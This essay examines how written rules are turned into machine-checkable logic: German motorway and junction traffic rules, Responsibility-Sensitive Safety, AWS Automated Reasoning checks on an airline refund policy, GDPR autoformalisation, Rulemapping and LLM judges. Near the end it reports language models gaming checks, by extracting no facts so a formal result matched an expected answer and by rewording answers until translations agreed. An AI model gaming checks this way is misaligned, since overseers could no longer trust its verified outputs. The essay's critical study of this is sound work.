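Traffic law is easier to examine than the grid company's rule, whose customers could not look up what "doing nothing" meant. Engineers who turn traffic law into formulas for automated vehicles have published the formulas and the numbers used in them. Courts have also interpreted many of the same rules for human drivers, so outsiders can compare the formulas with those interpretations.

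One reason to write traffic rules as logic is to settle liability when two automated vehicles collide and it is unclear which was at fault. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), propose treating traffic rules as engineering requirements. They argue that a vehicle cannot be held responsible for a collision if its manufacturer can prove that it always meets those requirements. This follows only if a court accepts the manufacturer's formal version of the rules, so who pays for a crash could depend on how that version defines "safe distance".

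### From statute to monitor

Ordinary logic combines true or false statements with words such as "and", "not" and "if". Traffic rules also concern the order and timing of events, so most formalisations use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that the car must eventually stop before the intersection if the light is red. Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not durations. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "at some point in the last three seconds".

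In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues divide the work of formalising traffic rules into codification and concretisation. Codification turns a legal sentence into a formula but leaves its predicates undefined. Concretisation defines those predicates in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, codification produces the specification and concretisation the labelling function. They find concretisation harder, and ask how large a distance must be to count as safe.

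In 2020 a team at the same university, the Technical University of Munich, extended the method to a set of motorway rules. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, start by collecting the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate each rule in precise German-law terms but in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it. Next they define the predicates, and finally they combine these into a formula. (Language models can now draft such formulas, as in *TR2MTL* (2024).)

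Their rule on safe distance roughly requires a vehicle to always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds. A monitor, a program that checks a drive against the formula, can apply this rule to a recording or a planned trajectory. But the predicates are computed first, and the monitor receives only their truth values, so a barely sufficient gap and an ample one both reach it as "true".

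Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and that this reason no longer applies once vehicles record everything around them. Recordings would settle many disputes about what happened, but people could still disagree about whether a car drove too slowly.

### Safe distance in numbers

German law sets no fixed value for a safe distance, according to Rizaldi and colleagues. What matters is that the following vehicle could stop behind the one in front if the latter braked unexpectedly, which depends on both speeds and on the road surface. The 2020 rules express this as

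d = v·t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v is the follower's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while w and c are the leader's speed and braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the leader travels while stopping.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 20 m between them. The table applies the formula under four sets of assumptions. The first row uses the values Maierhofer and colleagues chose, and the last uses those from a worked example by Rizaldi and colleagues.

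| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Distance required | Is 20 m safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 10.0 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 11.1 m | Yes |
| 1.0 s | 10.0 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 32.1 m | No |
| 0.3 s | 8.0 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 22.4 m | No |
| 1.0 s | 8.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² | 30.0 m | No |

With every other parameter at its 2020 value, the gap stops being safe once the reaction time exceeds about 0.6 s or the follower's braking falls below about 8.4 m/s². Maierhofer and colleagues give the leader a higher braking value because they assume that vehicles in front can brake harder than those behind. They give no reason for the particular values, which appear in a list of "user-defined parameters".

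A manufacturer can measure how quickly its own car reacts and how hard it brakes on a given surface. If the car takes a full second to react, a model that uses 0.3 s is wrong. But the manufacturer can't test the brakes of every car its vehicle will follow, so somebody has to decide whether "safe" means safe behind a typical car or behind one with the best brakes on the market. Somebody also has to decide whether avoiding a collision is enough. The 11.1 m in the first row is the distance a car covers in 0.37 s at that speed, whereas a driver who follows the two-second rule would leave 60 m.

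A monitor can report a margin as well as a verdict, showing how robustly a car complied. The 2025 survey lists this among the advantages of temporal logic. In the example, the car has a margin of 8.9 m under the 2020 values but falls 10 m short under the 2017 values. Even a large margin under one team's values therefore does not guarantee that the car complies under another's.

### "Endangered", "obstructed" and "as soon as possible"

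Under section 5(4) of the German road traffic regulations, a driver who overtakes must not endanger anyone following when moving to the left lane, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the road user being overtaken. Rizaldi and colleagues consulted court decisions and legal commentaries before formalising these duties, and found that a driver may pull out even if a following car then has to slow down, provided that it can do so safely. They therefore interpret both not endangering and not obstructing someone as keeping a safe distance. The first duty becomes "always, if the car is beginning to overtake, it keeps a safe distance from the vehicle behind".

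They wrote the definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved that their safe-distance check is sound and complete, meaning that it approves a gap exactly when the two cars cannot collide, given the assumed reaction time and braking. Isabelle then generated the monitor's code, which makes programming errors unlikely.

However, the proof covers only collisions, not the danger and obstruction that the statute addresses. If the overtaking car is doing 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) and the slower car 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), as at the start of the team's test run, the formula with the 2017 values lets the faster car pull back in with a gap of only 1.4 m, because its higher speed would carry it further than the slower car before it stopped. The calculation is right, but many drivers would call a car that pulled in that close an obstruction, and probably a danger.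 The team's legal analysis also says that a returning driver must not force others to brake, which the formula doesn't test. A car could return at a provably safe distance and then slow gently, forcing the driver behind to brake.

The monitor also needs a definition of "overtaking", so it looks for four moments: when the car first touches the lane divider, when it is fully in the left lane, when it touches the divider again, and when it is fully back in its original lane. If it finds the first two without the last two, it discards them. This means the monitor does not count a driver who swings out in front of a faster car and stays in the left lane as overtaking, and never applies the rule against endangering the car behind. It does count a driver who moves left and comes back without passing anybody. The definition is a reasonable way to find ordinary overtaking in a recording, but it narrows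 a legal duty, which someone reading only the formula would miss.

The team first took "as soon as possible" to mean that the car starts merging when, and only when, the gap to the slower car is large enough. They ran the monitor on a trajectory from an existing controller, in which a car overtakes a slower one and starts to return after 7.3 seconds. The trajectory satisfied the other rules but failed this one, because at some point the car could have returned and didn't. It passed when the team tried a weaker formula, under which the car may merge only if the gap is large enough.

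The facts of the drive had not changed. The original formula seems too strict, since it requires the car to start moving over the moment the gap becomes safe. But the weaker one drops the duty to return, so a car that stayed in the left lane until its exit would satisfy it. Rizaldi and colleagues mention another temporal logic that could allow a fixed grace period, though someone would have to choose how many seconds it lasts.

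### Thresholds for slow driving and stopping

Another section of the German regulations forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that one impedes traffic. In the 2020 formula, a car preserves the flow of traffic if its speed is less than 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the highest speed it could properly drive. Where there is no speed limit, the formula uses 36.66 m/s, or about 132 km/h, so a car on an open motorway complies at anything above 78 km/h. If the threshold were 10 m/s, the car would have to exceed 96 km/h, and one doing 90 km/h would no longer comply. The same 15 m/s applies to lorries, whose top speed is set at 80 km/h, so a lorry doing 30 km/h on an empty motorway doesn't impede traffic under this formula.

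The formula allows for some good reasons to drive slowly, including a slow vehicle ahead and a limited view of the road, but not for a mattress coming loose on the roof.

Some of the other thresholds may have legal authority. For example, the rule on passing vehicles on the right lets a car go "slightly" faster than a queue in the left lane. The team defines "slightly" as less than 20 km/h faster and cites a legal commentary for the rule. But this number appears in the same "user-defined" list as the 0.3 s reaction time, so a lawyer auditing the list would have to trace each value to find out whether courts had settled it or an engineer had picked it.

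*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) applies the same method to junctions. The regulations require a driver at a stop sign to stop and give way, while the formula requires the car to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line. A driver who stops completely for two seconds, looks both ways and moves off breaks the formal rule. At a yellow light, the formula requires a car to stop if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, ignoring reaction time, stopping at that limit takes about 24 m. At 3 m/s² it would take about 32 m. A car 28 m from the junction must therefore stop if the limit is 4 m/s², but may continue if it is 3 m/s².

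The intersection rules also define "endanger", but differently from the overtaking rules. One car endangers another if it causes the other to brake, or if they occupy the area where their paths cross within a second or half a second of each other, depending on which goes first. "Causes" means that the second car is at most 15 m behind and is slowing by at least 1 m/s². The definition doesn't consider whether the second car would have braked anyway, so a driver who brakes for a pothole counts as having been made to brake by the car in front, while one who brakes sharply at 16 m does not. The two definitions may be justified because different legal provisions apply to overtaking and to junctions. But a certificate stating "no road user was endangered" would be hard to interpret without knowing which definition the verifier had used.

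### How recorded drivers fared

The Munich team checked several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles against the motorway rules. Only 36.56% of the vehicles obeyed every rule tested. Compliance was 62.92% for safe distance and 77.92% for speed limits, but 99.17% for the rule on passing on the right and 99.79% for traffic flow.

These figures depend on both how people drove and how the rules were defined. A posted speed limit leaves little to interpret, so the 22% who failed that rule were mostly speeding. The result for safe distance is less clear. The rule assumes a reaction time of 0.3 s, which is realistic for a computer but lenient for human drivers, yet more than a third of them still failed. A longer reaction time would increase the required distance for every moving car, so adapting the rule to humans could only have increased the number of violations. Many people probably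 do follow too closely, though the study doesn't report how many of the failures were brief or slight.

The 99.79% for traffic flow is weak support for the 15 m/s threshold. Hardly anyone drives that slowly on a motorway, so the recordings contain few cases that could distinguish a good threshold from a bad one. The threshold could matter more for an automated vehicle, because a planner that saves energy within the rules might settle at 79 km/h, which few human drivers would choose on an open motorway.

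At the two recorded junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. Maierhofer and colleagues call this low, since most vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. The violators mainly rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. The percentage counts both as violations, although rolling through is a clear breach of a duty to stop and stopping with the front wheels just over the line is closer to borderline.

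None of this shows which definition is correct. Judging definitions by compliance would favour whichever one excused the most drivers, but a rule against tailgating is supposed to change how people drive. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a different approach, which Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues used with a system for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. They simulated overtaking manoeuvres and had domain experts interpret them, to check whether the system correctly identified when overtaking was safe. This at least compares the formula with people's judgement of particular cases, although experts can disagree about borderline ones.

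### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and "reasonable" assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, is a rival set of formal driving rules that doesn't start from a statute. It requires a car to avoid causing a collision as long as other road users stay within "reasonable" limits, such as a maximum braking rate for the car in front. Its formula for following distance resembles the German one but also allows for the follower speeding up during its reaction time. In the example at 108 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and the 2020 braking rates, letting the follower accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second raises the required distance from 32.1 m to 39.3 m.

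Deciding what counts as "reasonable" requires judgement. A car that had to allow for anything another driver might conceivably do could never drive, so RSS has to exclude some behaviour that is physically possible. Its inventors left the numerical limits for regulators to set. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model should make about other road users but doesn't prescribe the numbers. Where regulators haven't set them either, the manufacturer chooses them.

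The 2022 intersection paper objects that RSS has no legal basis, because its rules don't come from national law. This is a fair criticism of the rules but a less persuasive one of the numerical values, since the German formulas also rely on values that no statute contains. RSS has the modest advantage of labelling its values as assumptions that someone with authority ought to set.

### Exceptions and judgement

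Some rules depend on circumstances that nobody listed, and better constants would not help with these. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* cites Henry Prakken's 2017 work on this problem in Dutch traffic law. Most traffic rules are concrete because drivers have to coordinate quickly, and Prakken considers these rules fairly easy to write in a formal language. The difficulty comes from a small number of open rules and their effect on all the others.

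The main general rule is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. It also creates an unwritten exception to every specific rule, because a driver must not do what a rule permits or requires if doing so would be dangerous. A formula for the rule on keeping right, for example, is therefore incomplete without a definition of danger. In that rule, "as much as possible" means as far right as is reasonable in the traffic at the time, not as close to the kerb as the car can physically go.

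In liability cases, Dutch courts also expect motorists to anticipate other people's mistakes, and what counts as foreseeable can depend on the place. One court remarked that in a large city such as Amsterdam, it is not unusual for people to cycle in the dark without lights. Some illegal driving is also socially acceptable, such as changing lanes illegally to pass a stationary vehicle when no one is coming. Prakken concludes that legal rules should guide an automated vehicle but not wholly govern it. He doubts that designers can guarantee lawful behaviour in advance when they can't predict the situations a vehicle will meet. He still wants the law written formally, because designers need something to check the vehicle against, whether it follows fixed rules, reasons about them or learns from examples.

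Formal methods can handle anticipated exceptions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) writes them into the condition that triggers the rule. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), the Queensland system instead ranks its rules and applies the higher-ranked one when two conflict. In 2019, Censi and colleagues developed ranking into a general method called "rulebooks", which arrange rules in a hierarchy. If a car can't satisfy them all, it breaks a less important one. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that this covers cases in which a vehicle has to break a rule to avoid a collision.

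Rulebooks address part of Prakken's argument. If a car's rulebook ranks "do not endanger anyone" above "do not cross the solid line", the car can go around a broken-down van without a separate exception for vans. But the ranking determines which rule prevails only after the car has classified the situation. If "endanger" includes making another driver brake by 1 m/s², the car may wait behind the van for as long as there is any oncoming traffic. A broad definition of danger can also give the car more freedom. If staying behind the van counts as endangering its own passengers, the car may cross the line whenever that seems less dangerous. Definitions matter more in higher-ranked rules because they determine when the car may ignore all the rules below.

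Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, separate detecting a violation from deciding what to do about it. They wrote the junction rules of the United Kingdom's Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into a logic program, and tested them in a small simulation with two junctions. A monitor tracks each stretch of road and records a potential violation if, for example, a vehicle doesn't stop at a red light. A validator then checks whether the vehicle was entitled to proceed. An ordinary car has committed a punishable violation, but an ambulance has an excuse and incurs no penalty.

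People without training in logic can read these rules, so they can more easily object to them. Separating violations from excuses is also useful, because the log records both that the ambulance crossed on red and why that was acceptable. In principle, a human official could replace the validator in unusual cases. But the simulated validator recognises only the excuses in its rules, and Sartor and colleagues leave the vagueness of legal terms, or "open texture", to future work. For example, the Highway Code tells drivers at a stop sign to wait for a "safe gap" before moving off, and translating that phrase into Logical English doesn't specify how many metres the gap must be.

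The monitor's definitions also limit which cases reach the validator. The German intersection rules, for example, count a vehicle moving at up to 0.1 m/s as standing still. If the monitor defined "stopped" the same way, a car that crept over the line at that speed on a red light would count as stopped throughout, and the case would never reach the validator.

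## Company policies and statutes translated into logic by language models

The Munich team needed people who understood both court decisions and temporal logic, and few organisations can afford to hire such people to formalise their own rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, in which language models draft logical formulas from a company's written policy. It is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a product that screens what chatbots tell people. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version with the same title (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives more detail.

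The service works much like a gatekeeper, but it approves statements instead of physical actions. A formal model of the company's policy is the specification, a solver is the verifier, and the rules that support an approval serve as a certificate. The service is at about level 5 on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues, where AI writes the formal parts and people audit them.

### From a policy document to variables and rules

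The policy model consists of variables, each with a type and a description in ordinary language, and of rules that connect them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses parental leave as an example. One rule is

isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave,

which makes a full-time employee eligible after more than 12 months.

To build the model, the service splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The service then uses a text-similarity measure to find and merge variables with similar names and descriptions. Merging can determine how the policy is interpreted. For example, if one passage of an airline's policy mentions the "day of travel" and another the "day of departure", merging them into one variable treats them as the same day, even for a passenger who checks in on Monday evening and takes off on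 Tuesday.

Language models later rely on the descriptions to translate each chatbot answer into the policy's variables, and AWS calls them the most important factor in translation accuracy. Its example of a good description defines tenureMonths as the number of complete months of continuous employment. "Continuous" means that somebody who resigned and came back three months later starts again from zero, which a policy requiring "12 months' service" might have left open. "Complete" means that an employee who has worked for 12 months and 20 days is counted as having 12 months, so they aren't eligible under the rule, which requires more than 12. That exclusion is probably a mistake. An auditor who reads only the rule would miss both effects.

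### A refund query, step by step

An and colleagues tried the service on Ryanair's refund policy and found several ambiguities. The most notable is in a sentence saying that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. It is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and took the delayed flight. Passenger-rights law may settle this for a real airline, so suppose a hypothetical airline has the same sentence in its policy and nothing else settles it.

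A passenger's flight was due to leave at noon. The aircraft left the gate at 4.50 p.m. and took off at 5.10 p.m. with her on board. She gives the chatbot these facts and asks for a refund, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible.

The service first translates this exchange into premises (the length of the delay and the fact that she travelled) and a claim (that she is eligible). A solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas, then compares the claim with the policy model. The result is Valid if the premises and rules together imply the claim, Invalid if they imply its opposite, and Satisfiable if they imply neither. If the premises contradict the rules, the result is Impossible.

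The result for this passenger depends on whether the rule was written to cover people who travelled, and on when the translator of the exchange decided the aircraft had "departed".

| Rule in the policy model | Departure means take-off (5 h 10 min late) | Departure means leaving the gate (4 h 50 min late) |
|---|---|---|
| A delay of five hours or more gives a right to a refund | Valid | Satisfiable |
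| A delay of five hours or more gives a right to a refund if the passenger did not travel | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |
| A passenger has a right to a refund if, and only if, the delay was five hours or more and they did not travel | Invalid | Invalid |

The rule covers only passengers who did not travel, and the solver doesn't infer that everyone else gets no refund. The second row may therefore look wrong, since a clerk who read the rule would probably refuse the refund. AWS recommends writing most rules in this if-then form. It advises customers to show users a Valid answer and block an Invalid one. For a Satisfiable answer, customers can add the missing condition, ask the user for more information or attach a caveat.

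All three rules also leave out the word "may". The service's notation has numbers, fixed categories and true-or-false values, but no operator for "may be entitled". A chatbot that tells the passenger she is eligible might therefore make a firmer promise than the airline did.

If she hadn't mentioned that she flew, the solver would have left that variable open. Under the second rule and the take-off reading, it would again return Satisfiable, with one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. This is a sensible way to treat missing facts, but it works only for facts that have a variable. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the result may be Valid. The service would probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS tells customers to treat such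 items as a warning.

An AWS reference page, *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, describes a Valid claim as having "no possible alternative interpretations". This can be true only of the logic, after the translation is fixed. The table has one Valid entry, and all the other cells give alternative interpretations of it.

### When translations disagree

Several language models separately translate each exchange into logic. An and colleagues used three in their tests. A translation's confidence score is the share of the models' translations that imply it, and by default the service requires all three to imply it.

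Suppose the airline describes its delay variable as "hours by which departure was delayed". Two models interpret this as the delay in take-off, and the third as the delay in leaving the gate. The service then returns an "ambiguous translation" result with no verdict on the refund. The result includes up to two competing translations, with example scenarios in which they lead to different outcomes. The airline may learn from these that "departure" has two meanings.

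A customer can lower the threshold. At 60%, the take-off translation would get a definite result, and the minority translation would produce a separate ambiguity warning. AWS ranks that warning as the most severe finding, so an application that uses the overall result would still receive it, but an application that looks only for a Valid finding would miss it.

AWS suggests asking the user for clarification or improving the variable descriptions. This passenger has already given both times, so asking her won't help. If the airline adds "measured to take-off" to the description, the models will probably agree from then on, and later passengers will trigger no warning. The airline will then have chosen how to interpret the rule, though it may think it has only fixed a translation error. AWS keeps numbered, unalterable versions of a policy, so an investigator could find out when the wording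 changed, though perhaps not why.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all three may tend to read a text the same way. The comparison covers only the exchange with the chatbot. An and colleagues describe just one translation of the policy itself, which people can then correct. The three models would all agree that the passenger travelled, so ambiguity in the policy about whether travellers get refunds would never trigger a warning.

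In the main worked example by An and colleagues, the correct answer depends on how an ambiguous term is read. A senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. Two Claude models checked the reply and accepted it. The service didn't, because the visitor could buy $15 of credits for $9 and bring the total down to $35.34. Solvers are good at finding such combinations. But the policy applies a 10% tax to the "final expense", and the calculation applies it to the money the visitor spends after using credits. If the term means the full admission fee, the visit costs $35.94 with credits and $35.75 without. The chatbot was then right, at least if seniors can't decline their discount, which carries a $10 processing fee. The three translations of the exchange were identical and had a confidence of 1.0.

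### Amazon's accuracy figures

An and colleagues at Amazon measured the accuracy of the company's own service. They started with a public set of questions about 59 documents and altered some of the correct answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory ones. This gave 377 valid examples and 186 that were not valid. They ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had corrected. They have not published the altered dataset.

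The headline figure is 99.4% "soundness", which means that 10 of the 1,689 decisions (0.6%) were wrong approvals. The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, a recall of 14.9%, so about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. A system that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, which is why they also report recall.

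Repeated translation made the service more cautious. With a single translation, it approved 27 wrong answers and 317 correct ones. When three language models judged the answers directly and had to agree, they approved 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones. For a chatbot that can pass difficult questions to a person, keeping wrong approvals to ten may justify many referrals. The test doesn't measure how the service handles borderline cases, because every example has one correct label.

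In the Ryanair trial, people spent several hours correcting the policy model. On 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. About a third of the items were new to the people making the corrections. Human labellers also chose the expected answers by hand, so the perfect soundness score means the service never approved an answer that they would have refused. A labeller who read the five-hour sentence differently might have scored it differently.

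An and colleagues also let a language model rewrite rejected answers using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. A rewrite can improve an answer by adding a condition such as "if you did not travel". But about a quarter of the answers that began with an ambiguous translation also became Valid within five rounds. A language model can reword an answer until the models' translations agree without anyone deciding what the policy means.

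### Comparing the formal policy with what its author meant

Intent formalisation is the attempt to turn what somebody meant into a specification that a machine can check. The specification's grammar is easy to check, but checking its meaning remains "an open challenge", according to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026).

A solver can miss errors in a translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a reversed "greater than" sign. The solver may report that both the correct and reversed formulas are satisfiable, although they mean different things. The paper describes a model trained to predict whether a translation is equivalent to a reference formula, but doesn't assume that every problem has only one correct formula. For the five-hour sentence, either of the first two rules in the table could serve as the reference.

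*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes another method, which needs no reference. It translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then uses a formal tool to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the method looks for the faulty step and tries to repair it. The paper tests the method on two Texas legal codes. The method can expose an unstable translation, but it may not expose an interpretation introduced in the first step. For example, if the first formula measures the delay to take-off and the English version states this plainly, the second formula will match the first.

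The author of the policy could also check the translation. Amazon's service can display the rules in structured English, and it produces a "fidelity report" that links each rule to the sentences supporting it and scores its accuracy. The report might not help the airline, since two different rules could cite the same sentence. Test cases seem more promising. The solver can generate a case such as "the flight left six hours late, the passenger travelled, and she is eligible for a refund", and a manager can see at once whether she agrees, without reading any logic.

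But she has to come across the right case, and one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. She may also never have thought about passengers who took the delayed flight, so there may be no earlier intention to check against. If so, her answer sets the policy, and the airline ought to record it as a decision rather than a bug fix.

### Which errors experts caught in formalised privacy law

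Legal experts can catch errors that a solver misses. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate parts of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One model wrote a short scenario, a formal rule and a list of facts. Four others scored the scenario, the format, the logic and the law from 0 to 100, and a sample passed if its average exceeded 70. A sample could therefore score zero on the law and still pass if its other three scores were perfect.

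Of the 400 samples that passed, six annotators reviewed 120, and a legal expert then reviewed their assessments. The paper gives no count of good and bad samples, so it shows what kinds of error survived but not how often. Three of the errors were:

- **Merging two organisations.** A manufacturer hired a health provider to examine its workers and then wanted their anxiety scores and medication records for its personnel department. The law lets health professionals process such data for occupational medicine. The formal rule treated the whole programme as one unit, so it let the employer use the data too.
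- **Making a procedural step a condition of a right.** A customer asked a company to hand over her data. The formal rule made an identity check part of having the right, when the check should only have come before the company released the data.
- **Taking facts from the wrong situation.** The question was whether a company could lawfully introduce a pre-ticked box for advertising. The extracted facts described its existing design, in which the box was unticked.

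The rules in these samples were coherent, and a program could run them. The annotators and the expert could recognise the errors because the law determined the correct answer.

In a fourth case, which comes closer to a hidden reading, an online pharmacy wanted to send marketing emails to a customer who had left the consent box empty. The company could rely on its "legitimate interests" only if the customer's rights did not override them. The models listed "rights not overriding legitimate interests" among the facts, although this was the legal conclusion in dispute. The logic then took it as given, like her name or her order. The reviewers thought that her leaving the box empty contradicted it.

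The program also treats any fact missing from the list as not established, so an exception that nobody mentioned doesn't apply. Amazon's solver would leave the exception undecided and report that the answer depends on it.

The study can't show how much experts disagree about borderline cases, because the annotators chose samples with "minimal ambiguity" and no two of them reviewed the same sample.

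### Precedents attached to vague elements

Rulemapping is a commercial method in which lawyers draw a statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions. It keeps the vague parts of the law separate and gives each one its own guidance. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested a version that uses language models to apply section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred. The offence requires an attack, a protected target, and a manner "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace".

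For each vague element, an expert writes a short note based on leading court decisions, official guidance and examples. A language model reads the note and a social media post and answers yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the answers. When a court clarifies "public peace", the expert can update the note for that element without changing the rest of the tree.

One post in the dataset calls for ethnic Germans to be "wiped out". Von Cossel finds an attack and a protected target but no offence because, according to a legal commentary, a majority population doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public-peace element requires. Other lawyers could dispute this, and they can see from the tree where to object and which authority to challenge.

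The main test used 868 posts. With the three best of six models, 80–86% of the posts the system flagged were labelled illegal, and it found 82–89% of the illegal posts. The same models flagged far more legal posts when they judged the whole offence in a single step, even with similar guidance in the prompt. But von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the other three models did worse. Across all six models, the share of illegal posts found ranged from 14% to 91% with the same tree and notes. The notes evidently left considerable room for the models to interpret the elements differently.

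Lay annotators labelled the posts, and the main test left out the 132 posts they disagreed on, which probably included many borderline cases. On a separate set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, at best 62% of flagged posts were illegal. That set contained only nine illegal posts, so a few more could easily change the figure.

The model must also label each element yes or no, with no option for posts that the precedents leave undecided. A single "no" on a required element clears the post. Von Cossel suggests that future work replace these labels with probabilities or add reasoning from earlier cases.

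### Proving the structure of a legal argument

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes using a language model to translate the law into a formal language and a small checker to verify the result, so that proof covers everything except the vague judgements. The checker can prove that a calculated result, such as a filing deadline, follows from the formal rules, but for a vague test it proves only that the argument has the right structure.

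One example is the power of the United States Congress to regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between states. Courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". The language model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and write a justification. The checker verifies that all five have an answer, that they come in the right order and that the conclusion follows. It doesn't guarantee that any of the answers is right.

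A certificate of this kind would have helped in the warehouse, because it would contain a separate entry for "obstructed", with a reason that the safety officer could contest, instead of a number among the equations. But the structure can also contain interpretations. In the paper's version of the test, a regulation fails if the activity isn't economic, whatever the other factors are. Lawyers might dispute that claim about constitutional law even if they accepted every individual answer.

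The formal language builds on Catala, a programming language for legislation. A Catala program returns one kind of error if two exceptions conflict and another if no rule applies, so it can report some ambiguities and gaps. But it would not report that "obstructed" is vague if an engineer had given the word a single definition.

Heydari and Leowald expect the vague area to shrink as courts decide more cases. They rely on the philosopher John Horty, who argues that courts rank reasons when they set precedents. Suppose a court has banned a moped from a park because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. A later court must then ban a motorised scooter that poses the same danger, but allow a child's tricycle, which doesn't. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way.

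The argument is plausible for areas of law with many decided cases. It is weaker for a company policy, because usually nobody publishes reasoned decisions about refunds. Somebody must also judge whether a slow mobility scooter poses "the same danger", which can be another borderline question. Precedents can also be overturned. In a case that Heydari and Leowald cite from Horty, an appeals court followed precedent and held that a dredge was not a vessel, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2005. A checker that relied on the earlier precedent would have certified the wrong classification.

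Heydari and Leowald concede that a formal rule may misstate the law, and they propose reducing this risk with worked examples from legal commentaries, automatically generated tests, and code that lawyers can read alongside the statute. As evidence that models can translate law, they cite the 99% soundness of Amazon's method, but that figure doesn't measure how faithfully the models translated the policies. They have not yet tested their own design against other systems.

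They would also use the checker to train the language model, rewarding translations that pass. They call this reward "non-gameable" because it goes only to translations the checker can certify. But the checker could certify two translations that give "departure" different meanings, and unless a test distinguished them, the model could receive the same reward for either. Nguyen and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem in models without such training. The models sometimes extracted no facts from a scenario, so that the formal result would match an expected answer of "false".

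## Language models that judge compliance with written rules

A developer can also give the written rule to a language model, without translating it into logic, and ask whether an action complies. This is level 2 on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues. Developers use such a model, called a judge, to screen chatbot answers, grade AI agents in safety tests and produce training data for other models. In each case, the judge's interpretation of the rule determines what counts as compliance.

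A model judge that answers only "compliant" doesn't show that the rule could be read another way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in American courts. In an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", Judge Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The paper argues that the model's answer looks like an empirical fact about English but leaves out the rival readings on which the case depended.

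Asking several models, as Amazon's service does, can reveal different readings of a rule. Experiments with panels of judges give some support to the idea that disagreement means the rule may be ambiguous, but much less to the idea that agreement makes a verdict safe to use.

### Which conditions need a judge

A rule usually imposes several conditions, and code can check some of them. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Somebody has to decide which conditions go to code and which go to a judge. An agent that works under thousands of regulations faces too many conditions for people to sort, so its developer may have a language model sort them. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tests whether models can do this.

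A model over-claims when it treats a condition that needs judgement as one that code can settle. For example, a program might check for "material" conflicts by looking for any mention of a conflict, and so clear every disclosure that contains one. This produces a hidden reading, because the crude test becomes the definition of "material", just as 80 cm became the definition of "obstructed". A model under-claims when it sends a judge a condition that code can settle, such as the comparison of dates. This wastes money but is easy to notice.

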